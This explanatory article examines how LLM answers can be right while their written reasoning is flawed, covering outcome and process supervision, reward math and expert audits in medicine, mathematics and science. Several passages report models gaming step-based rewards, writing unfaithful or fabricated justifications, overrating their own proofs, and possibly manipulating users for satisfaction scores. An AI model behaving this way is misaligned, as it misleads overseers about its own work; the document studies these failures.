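# Expert review of language model outputs: how correct-looking answers can hide flawed reasoning

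## What expert review checks, and how a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning

In expert review of language model outputs, a domain expert reads what a large language model has written and judges whether it is sound. A domain expert is a person trained in the subject of the output, such as a physician, a physicist or a mathematician. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and writes by repeating this prediction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. When asked a physics question, they usually give an answer along with some working, which can contain a mistake even when the answer is correct. Ordinary testing tends to miss such mistakes, and a common recommendation is to have an expert look for them.

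Models write out steps because doing so improves their answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that a model did better on simple logic and math problems when its instructions included worked examples or just told it to think step by step. The resulting text is called a chain of thought. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" to produce this text unprompted.

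Most tests don't check the reasoning behind an answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and the examiner compares only the final answer, such as a number, a choice or a diagnosis, with the key. A program can do this thousands of times at almost no cost, and the comparison requires no knowledge of physics, whereas checking a derivation takes someone who knows the subject and will read every line. Training often relies on final answers for the same reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the conventional method as rewarding a model whenever its final answer matches the key. This is called outcome supervision; process supervision rewards the individual steps instead. The paper criticizes the conventional method because a model can reach the right answer through bad logic or lucky errors and still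 receive the reward.

### Three things a reviewer might judge

A model's written reasoning, the steps it sets out to support its final answer, is distinct from the internal computation that actually produced the answer. Readers see the final answer in full but often only part of the written reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders may get a summary. The computation is a vast amount of arithmetic on stored numbers, and nobody can read it from the text.

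A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer, even though it reads as if it does. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, compares the style to a tutor helping a student think through a problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such rationales give an impression of transparency and can mislead. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, distinguish plausible explanations, which resemble the way a person would reason, from faithful ones, which reflect what led to the answer. Human raters usually judge plausibility and overlook faithfulness. Experiments that alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes suggest that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

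An expert who has only the written output therefore judges the reasoning as an argument. If any step is false, the argument is flawed, whatever happened inside the model. A reader can rely on the argument if every step is true and the steps are enough to establish the answer, even if the model reached that answer another way. This review doesn't establish that the model understands the problem, but a person who has to sign off on a calculation needs to know whether the argument is sound.

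### Cancelling the sixes

Striking out both 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. The 6 in 16 stands for six and the 6 in 64 stands for sixty, so the 6s are not a common factor that can be cancelled. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

Algebra shows how lucky the first case is. Write the fraction as (10a + b)/(10b + c), where b is the digit to strike out. Striking out b gives a/c, and cross-multiplying shows that this is correct exactly when c(9a + b) = 10ab. For 16/64, both sides are 60. For 12/24, the left side is 44 and the right side is 20. There are 720 fractions of this form with digits from 1 to 9 that are not all the same, and the method works for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Someone who cannot reduce fractions would get full marks on a test of those four by using this method.

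People do not always notice when a right answer comes from a wrong method. In a foreword to *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from Haim Shapira, who once "simplified" 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s in front of a probability class of engineering students. Nobody commented for more than a minute and a half. The paper's web page recommends the example as a reply to students who complain of getting no credit for a right answer reached by a wrong method.

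### Four combinations of answer and reasoning

There are four cases, because the answer can be right or wrong and the reasoning sound or flawed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each occurs. The team took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and had three leading models answer each with a solution in numbered steps. Physicists read most of the 237 solutions, a pair of LLMs separately debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. For each solution, the team recorded whether the final answer was correct and identified the first false step, if any.

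| | No error in the written reasoning | Error in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | 83 |

The cell is empty partly because the questions were carefully prepared. A sound solution is marked wrong when the key is wrong or the question has more than one defensible answer. One question on metal fatigue could only be solved by assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would have lost the mark even if its reasoning was sound. Yeadon and colleagues dropped questions like this and corrected the key for 14 of those they kept.

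The 24 solutions in the upper right contain hidden flaws, which are errors in the written reasoning of an output whose final answer is correct. An answer key cannot detect these flaws because it can only be used to compare final answers. On these data, a program that flags every solution whose answer differs from the key catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raises no false alarms. Its recall, the share of flawed outputs that a checker flags, is 78% overall but zero on hidden flaws, however many there are.

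One of the 24 closely resembles the 16/64 example. The question asked how many of a certain set of numbers (the eigenvalues of a problem in theoretical physics) lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the non-zero ones come in exactly equal pairs, counted one pair plus zero, and answered three. The two numbers it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so three is correct. If the cutoff had been 11.8, the correct answer would have been two, which is impossible if the non-zero numbers come in equal pairs.

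The number of hidden flaws a review finds depends on what it counts as a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues counted false statements, including those in an approach the model later abandoned, but not missing derivations, so long as the model's statements were true. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which asks an LLM to audit solutions to mathematics problems, is stricter about gaps. Its instructions count guessing and skipped steps as flaws, and a single unsupported step is enough to fail the solution. A correct answer with half its proof missing could therefore pass the first review and fail the second, which makes flaw rates from different audits hard to compare.

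Some faults can be present even when every sentence in an answer is true. Solution hacking is reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that bypasses the skill the question was meant to test, as when a pupil picks the right option because it is the longest. A potemkin occurs when a model correctly answers questions that would show a person understands a concept, but fails to use the concept correctly. For example, a model might define prime numbers perfectly and then list 51 as one. Reading one solution closely may not reveal either fault, so researchers look for them by asking further questions.

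### The case for domain experts

Yuan and colleagues list domain expertise, along with models, data and computing power, as a requirement for evaluating a model. Experts help choose what to measure, and they read outputs for failures that automated scores miss. In healthcare, for example, they can judge whether a recommendation is appropriate as well as accurate. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* that human evaluators can consider reasoning and context, which traditional automated measures of text quality do not.

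Hidden flaws take expertise to find partly because the quality of the prose is a poor guide to the quality of the argument. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which 38 models worked through 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage added to the question. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, yet the quality and coherence of the explanations held up. Most of these failures were wrong answers, which an answer key would have caught. But a reader with neither a key nor a knowledge of economics would have had little to go on, and a key can't reveal flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

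Experts can also review a solution without seeing the reference answer. This is called answer-blind review, and it is meant to keep reviewers from assuming that the steps are sound because the result is correct. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had access to the reference answers when they settled their labels. They concede that this could have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss, so their count of 24 may be too low.

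### Doubts about the recommendation

Many hidden flaws do no harm. Of the 24 in the physics study, eight were in exploratory passages or in steps the model later repaired, seven were in supplementary remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result. Only two were load-bearing errors, meaning that the argument for the final answer fails unless someone repairs them. One was the error about the equal pairs. The other was in an answer about whether one of a violin's resonance frequencies goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered that it goes down, but gave the wrong reason, that an amplitude decreases. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

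*ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps in reasoning traces connect, likewise found that errors in single steps rarely affect the final answer. Many of these errors occur in lines of reasoning that the model later abandons. Errors are especially unlikely to change the answer to a multiple-choice question, since a model can write down the wrong molecule halfway through and still choose the right option.

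Whether a right answer is enough depends on what the reader needs. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. That seems right when the reader needs only a number and can check it independently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the models even where results are hard to verify. A mathematical proof consists of its argument, so there is no separate answer to rely on if the reasoning is wrong. Even when the final answer is right, a student may copy a false side remark into their notes.

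Experts are scarce, and they make mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues could get physicists to review only 174 of their 237 solutions. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. Szymanski and colleagues observed teaching specialists who were helping to build a chatbot for university instructors, and found that they grew tired of repetitive evaluation tasks. Answer keys can also be wrong. In the physics study, 16 of the 99 reference answers examined closely were incorrect or physically defective. Because of such errors, the auditors in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), all physicists working in their own subfields, checked the question and its reference solution before attributing an error to the model. They labeled benchmark, grader and model errors separately.

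It remains unclear whether machines already check better than experts. An LLM judge, a language model used to grade or check another model's output, is cheap and does not get bored, but Szymanski and colleagues caution that it inherits the biases of the models it assesses. Shao and colleagues ran many independent machine checks on each mathematical proof, then ran further checks to confirm any reported problem. In their last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, the checker first learned from proofs that experts had graded. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that automated auditors raised too many alarms. A domain expert made every decision and read all 436 problems before release. Formal proofs need much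 less human judgement because they are written in a language such as Lean, which lets software check every step, but most of what LLMs write is not in that form.

*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) recommends that a domain expert oversee evaluations like its own, but it also provides the most awkward case for that recommendation. Before testing a system on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the problems and the official solutions. The model found several errors that the researchers could not find mentioned publicly, and they confirmed that the errors were real.

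## Why marking and training on final answers lets flawed reasoning through

Checking answers against a key misses every case where flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. The number of such cases depends on how often a model's reasoning is flawed and how often flawed reasoning still leads to the right answer, and marking final answers doesn't reveal either rate.

### The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning

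The share of correct answers that come with unsound reasoning can be calculated from three probabilities. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use them to analyze training in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, and they apply equally well to marking. Let p be the probability that a model's written reasoning is sound, meaning accurate and complete. Let α be the probability that the final answer is correct when the reasoning is sound, and β the same probability when the reasoning is unsound.

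Out of all attempts, a share pα are sound and correct, and a share (1 − p)β are unsound and correct. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect, divides the second share by the total:

unsound share of correct answers = (1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β)

Suppose that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer (α = 1) and unsound reasoning reaches it 25% of the time (β = 0.25). If 60 of 100 attempts are sound, all 60 get the right answer, and so do 10 of the other 40. Of these 70 correct answers, 10, or about 14%, come from unsound reasoning. If only 20 of the 100 attempts are sound and α and β stay the same, those 20 get the right answer and so do 20 of the other 80. Half of the 40 correct answers then come from unsound reasoning.

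The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labeled are close to the first case. Of these solutions, 55% had no error, and 22% of the flawed ones still had the right answer. By the formula, 16% of the solutions with right answers had unsound reasoning, though most of those flaws were harmless.

### Hard questions and guessable answers

Another way to write the result is as a ratio. For every correct answer with sound reasoning, there are (1 − p)/p × β/α correct answers with unsound reasoning. The first factor grows as questions get harder, because p falls. The second grows as answers get easier to guess. With α still at 1, the unsound share of correct answers is:

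| Attempts with sound reasoning | If unsound reasoning succeeds 25% of the time | If unsound reasoning succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 4% |
| 5% | 83% | 16% |

The share should therefore rise with difficulty if the answers stay equally easy to guess, but they may not. A hard question often has a more complicated answer, and the share falls from 14% in the second row of the middle column to 4% in the third row of the last column. In contrast, picking at random on a multiple-choice question with four options already gives a β of 25%, no matter how hard the question is.

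The form of the answer is only a rough guide to β. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand, and 64 different guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a small model answer competition problems with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. These included the correct answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark.

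Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized some answers from its pretraining data. They call solutions "Miracle Steps" when they go through invalid steps and then suddenly arrive at the correct result. On problems where the model had done this, its 64 guesses included the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where its solutions had other kinds of hidden flaw. This fits memorization, but as they acknowledge, it is only a correlation.

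Audits have found low rates of sound reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports sound reasoning behind 54% of correct answers to problems from a Chinese preliminary contest, but behind none of 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

### How a lucky solution earns its reward

So far the flaws only affect the marking. Outcome supervision also feeds them back into the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and each update makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. One widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

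1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question.
2. A program gives each solution 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's "advantage".
4. The update raises the probability of the whole text of a solution with a positive advantage, and lowers it for a negative one.

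The fourth step reinforces flawed reasoning because it applies the same advantage to every word of the solution. A false step in a lucky solution therefore becomes more likely, along with the rest of that solution. In the case where 20% of attempts are sound, another 20% are correct by luck, so the average score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Every correct solution then has an advantage of about +1.22, whether it is sound or lucky.

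Although outcome supervision rewards some unsound reasoning, Wen and colleagues prove that it improves reasoning on average. Most unsound attempts give a wrong answer, and in the same example each of those has an advantage of about −0.82. The average over all 80 unsound attempts, including those that reach the right answer, is −0.31. In general, sound reasoning has an average advantage of (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and unsound reasoning has −p(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. The first is positive and the second negative whenever α is larger than β. The proof also assumes that the group is large and includes both right and wrong answers.

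Training can reinforce a particular shortcut even when unsound reasoning as a whole has a negative advantage. This happens whenever the shortcut's success rate is above the group's average score. If the average is 40%, a trick that works 60% of the time has a positive advantage. If a shortcut always works on the training questions, it earns the same reward as the proper method. For example, a model trained only on the four fractions for which cancelling the digits works would score just as well by cancelling them as by simplifying properly.

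Some training uses human judgement instead of an answer key. People rate or compare answers, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. This can reward good explanations, which a key can't, but the reward then depends on what the raters notice. If a confident, fluent passage leads a rater to miss an error, it gets the same reward as a sound one, and a higher reward than an honest admission of being stuck. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that models can learn to please human evaluators at the expense of the real task. Mang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning can increase a model's tendency to make up plausible justifications.

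### Early experiments on process supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The team, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. In the purest outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team trained it on those with the right final answer. In the simplest process version, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

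Some versions also used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. The team trained one kind on final answers and another on step labels from people who had marked the first major mistake in each solution. For each system, human annotators then took 200 problems it had answered correctly and checked the steps of its solutions for errors.

| Training | How the system chose its solution | Errors in reasoning, among correct answers | Wrong final answers |
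|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a step-label reward model | Step-label reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

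The systems in the first two rows would score nearly the same against an answer key, but the one trained on final answers had a flaw in almost twice as many of its solutions with correct answers. These figures are noisy, however. The 19.8% for the system trained on final answers becomes 7.9% if both annotators had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one was enough, and this range overlaps with the imitating model's.

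One of the flawed solutions contained an obvious error. The task was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

In the lower rows, a reward model trained only on final answers surprisingly improved the reasoning almost as much as one trained on step labels. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a false step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behavior can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might do well by manipulating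 its users.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more data. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The team used the labels to train a reward model that picked the best of many solutions, but not to train the model that solved the problems. The reward model picked a solution with the right final answer on 78.2% of the test problems, more than a reward model trained on final answers did. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on step labels scored 72.9% and the one trained on final answers scored 63.8%.

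The study by Lightman and colleagues is often taken as the standard evidence for process supervision, but it provides little evidence about flawed reasoning behind correct answers. They graded the solutions their reward models selected by final answer alone and did not report how many of the correct ones contained reasoning errors. They also gave people mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers to label, so only about 14% of the labeled solutions reached the correct answer.

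In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used their best step-trained reward model in place of human labelers to judge whole solutions as right or wrong. Smaller reward models learned more from these verdicts than from verdicts based on the answer key. The researchers attributed this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the key marks as correct.

### Training on expert grades and rubrics

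Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, so training on them requires judging the argument. At DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. They then trained a checker to predict these scores, rewarding it more the closer its score was to the expert's.

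Rewarding the checker for accurate scores created the same problem. It could correctly give a bad proof a 0, cite an error that wasn't there, and still earn the full reward. So the mathematicians also graded the checker's written criticisms, and the team trained another model to judge whether the errors they cited were real and justified the score. When the team added this model's judgments to the reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

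The model that wrote the proofs tended to call its own work correct even when the checker easily found flaws. The team therefore based 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on its self-assessment. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults, and zero if the model calls it perfect.

Experts graded the finished system's best proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. These results show that training on expert grades can produce very good proofs, but not how much of the improvement came from the grades, because the system also searched extensively, refining a pool of candidate proofs for up to 16 rounds.

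Mang and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model on the same problems. One copy was rewarded for its final answer, and the other received a score from 0 to 10 for its whole solution, based on a rubric written for each problem. A rubric might require the solution to check that it never divides by zero.

Mang and colleagues measured success by whether any of 1,024 attempts at a problem was correct, which gives a model many chances to be right by luck. A model that always reasons unsoundly but is right 25% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts. So they also measured success by counting only attempts whose reasoning passed a check. By that measure, the model trained on answers solved 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems and the one trained on rubrics solved 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67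 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than experts, wrote these rubrics. It also scored the examples from which the reward model learned and checked the reasoning in the final comparison. Mang and colleagues found that its checks agreed well with human annotators and didn't favor their own model. But even among solutions with correct answers and the top rubric score of 10, 17.6% had flawed reasoning.

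Outcome supervision can also leave very little reasoning to review. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each model's written reasoning off early to see whether its answer changed, which would show that the model relied on the reasoning. They also gave the reasoning to a second model without the question, to test whether it was sufficient to support the answer. In their main experiment, reliance fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and sufficiency fell on 17.

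On matrix puzzles, for example, the model got better at giving the answer while its working shrank to a vague plan, probably because many of these puzzles didn't need written reasoning. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Both measures improved when Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a few good examples of reasoning. Adding the two measures to the reward also improved them, without any loss of accuracy.

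### The case for outcome supervision

The strongest evidence for outcome supervision is how good the models trained with it have become. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes training with simple rules for checking answers. It argues that progress depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power rather than large-scale human annotation. The model began to check and reconsider its own work without being shown how.

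Models have since helped prove some of the hardest theorems in mathematics, so they clearly do more than guess. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an AI proof that human experts have worked through. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself in November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean.

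It is harder to say what these proofs imply about final-answer rewards, because outcome training is only one of several stages in building a model, and the proofs don't show how much it contributed. A proof in Lean also differs from an answer on a test. The software accepts it only if every step is valid, so rewarding a model for passing Lean's checks rewards its reasoning. In the formula, β is zero, so the unsound share is also zero, however rarely the model reasons well.

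Wen and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They compared a model before and after outcome training, counting a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and correct reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. An LLM judged the reasoning, with some manual checks. This is compatible with Mang and colleagues' finding that rewarding answers can improve reasoning and that rewarding reasoning can improve it further.

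Marking only final answers also costs less. In the DeepMind experiment, outcome supervision needed at most four tokens (words or pieces of words) of human-provided answer per question, while imitation needed hundreds. Outside mathematics, labels require scarcer experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes accurate labels for errors in long reasoning as expensive and slow to produce. Its dataset for testing checkers has expert labels in fields from surgery to law, but only 40 of the solutions are in law. Researchers are still extending the approach, and *BioPRM* (2026) trains a checker on labeled steps from biological protocols.

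Models can also exploit rewards for steps. DeepSeek tried such rewards early in its work on R1 and gave up on them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct, and thought that using a model as the judge would inevitably lead to exploitation. Later experiments bear this out:

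- In *ScalePRM* (2025), part of the reward was the average score of the steps. The reward climbed throughout training, and so did the number of steps.
- In one version of the training in *Stop Summation* (2025), the reward calculation penalized solutions with more steps. The model learned to write everything as one enormous step, which defeated the purpose of checking steps.
- In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learning to edit video earned more and more for its process while its results got worse. It kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result.

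The usual remedy is to keep some reward for the outcome. The video-editing researchers phased out the process reward partway through training. This largely fixed the problem, but the model scored only slightly higher than one trained on outcomes alone (0.568 against 0.559 on three types of task). Another option is to replace the learned judge with a program. *VeriLogic* (2026) scores a model's final answer and its submitted proof separately, so a model that gives a right answer with a failed proof doesn't receive the reward for the proof. The program still doesn't check every sentence of the explanation.

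Perhaps a checker can learn to judge steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checker only for predicting whether a solution's outcome is correct. Examining the steps helps the checker predict the outcome, so it gets better at examining them. This assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome, which isn't true when a solution reaches the correct answer despite a hidden flaw. If the label comes from an answer key, a checker that spots the flaw and rejects the solution loses its reward.

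## Audits in which experts reread answers already marked correct

Since 2024, at least four research teams have had experts read the reasoning behind models' answers to hard questions in medicine, mathematics and science. The share of correct answers found to have flawed reasoning ranged from about 1% to about 50%, largely because the teams counted different things as flaws.

### Physicians grade GPT-4V

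The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs a quiz called the Image Challenge, which shows a medical image and offers five possible answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 of these questions to GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. They told it to write three sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning. Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions in their own field, then graded GPT-4V's sections with access to the journal's answer and explanation.

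GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, which isn't significantly different, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct choices, or about 60 of 169, had a flaw in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct choices, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. These add up to more than 35.5% because some answers had flaws in more than one section.

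In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence but did not recognize that two skin lesions shown at different angles came from the same disease. In another, it answered correctly but gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, which looks similar but has a very different cause. A doctor would probably worry more about the second case, since ruling out similar-looking conditions is a large part of diagnosis.

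The physicians graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and a section could lose the top grade for missing minor details. Jin and colleagues don't say whether one "partially correct" section was enough to make an answer count as flawed. Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. For the 34 questions in general internal medicine, a second physician also graded the answers, and the team calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for the knowledge and 0.47 for the image description, so the physicians agreed least about image descriptions, where flaws were most common.

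The team also compared how often each physician answered correctly with the percentage of hidden flaws that physician found. The two rankings had a correlation of 91.7%, where 100% would mean an identical order. Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, which suggests that reviewers need to be able to solve a problem to spot bad reasoning about it. The evidence is weak, because there were only nine physicians and each graded a different specialty, sometimes with as few as 13 questions. GPT-4V's explanations may simply have been worse in the specialties where the physicians did well.

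Raters judged the same model much more favorably in a study that asked which of two explanations they preferred. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, showed health professionals an explanation by GPT-4V and one by human experts for each of 150 exam questions, without saying which was which. For the 95 questions that GPT-4V had answered correctly, the raters had no preference in 61 cases, preferred the human explanation in 19 and preferred GPT-4V's in 15. But an explanation can be as appealing as an expert's and still contain an error, and the raters looked for specific errors only in the 55 wrong answers. They did record that 15 of the 95 correct answers contained no interpretation of the image.

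GPT-4V is now obsolete, so the 35.5% is mainly of historical interest, but newer models also have trouble with images. The manual audit in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found them choosing the right answer without access to the image, and justifying answers with features that the image didn't contain. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), researchers replaced a heart tracing with a blank picture. GPT-5 mini described a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and correctly diagnosed a complete heart block. It had invented the findings, and presumably worked out the diagnosis from the text of the question.

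### Three solutions to competition problems

Guo and colleagues applied a stricter standard to mathematics. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, contains 204 competition problems, of which 146 require an answer and the rest require a proof. Two models trained with outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller QwQ-32B, wrote solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then read these alongside the official solutions. They accepted a solution's reasoning only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, so a gap counted as a flaw even if nothing in the solution was false.

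The models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly, and 58 of those answers (49.6%) had sound reasoning. The share with sound reasoning was highest, at 57.7%, for problems from an online forum for competitors. The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share with flaws, but its table and totals are consistent only if it is the share with sound reasoning. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning, but this is a very small sample. If one in five such answers really had sound reasoning, a sample of 13 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

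The published examples vary widely in seriousness. In one problem, a triangle has a side AB of length 5, and the task is to find the value of an expression that involves the unknown side AC. The model put the corner C in the wrong place and arrived at 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where x is the length of AC. It then stated that this equals 3. The right answer is 3, but the model's working doesn't support it, because the expression equals 3 only if AC has length zero. If AC is 10, for example, the expression equals 7.

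Another problem is to find the largest possible root m of x⁵ − 10x³ + ax² + bx + c when all five roots are real. The model assumed that the other four roots are equal, which gives m = 4. Its general argument only showed that m is at most about 4.47, and it merely asserted that "discriminant analysis" excludes the values in between. The answer is right, and a short proof fills the gap. The roots add up to 0 and their squares to 20. The other four roots therefore add up to −m, so their squares add up to at least m²/4. This gives m² + m²/4 ≤ 20, so m ≤ 4.

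The errors in the third example hardly affect the solution. A station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it didn't use the week before. If it uses A in week 1, what is the probability that it uses A in week 7? The model calculated the probability week by week and correctly got 61/243. It then checked this with a general formula that had a sign error, made a second sign error when it substituted the numbers, and got 61/243 again. Guo and colleagues call the derivation doubly flawed, but the week-by-week calculation had already established the answer.

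All three solutions count equally towards the flawed half. Guo and colleagues sorted the flaws by type: 59.8% were logical fallacies and 34.1% were guesses. They didn't sort them by whether the answer depended on them, so we can't use the 49.6% to work out how often it did. Different annotators reviewed each label over three rounds, which probably improved the labels but doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed independently.

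### Shortcuts that earn full marks

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba looked for solution hacking instead of false steps. By their definition, a solution is a hack if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it uses a shortcut in place of the targeted reasoning. The shortcut must fall outside the methods that experts accept for the task, and must not provide a valid derivation of the answer. They apply the definition through three questions:

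1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the question was meant to test? Guessing an incidental value doesn't count.
2. Does the shortcut bypass the targeted skill? A method that exercises the skill in a different way from the reference solution is fine.
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

A solution that tests candidate answers can pass or fail review, depending on whether it rules out the alternatives. Asked to identify a salt of the metal thallium, one model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass, as the question required. It never checked thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). In another solution, a model used the data to derive an equation relating the masses of two metals. It then tried iron, checked that it met every condition, and used the equation to exclude the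 alternatives.

Ren and colleagues sort hacks into five strategies and a category for everything else. An LLM detector produced the shares below. It is better at detecting shortcuts than at classifying them.

| What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches numerically where the question expects a derivation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Tries candidates without showing that the list is complete | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
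| Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Guesses or recalls a formula it should derive | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Guesses or recalls an answer and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
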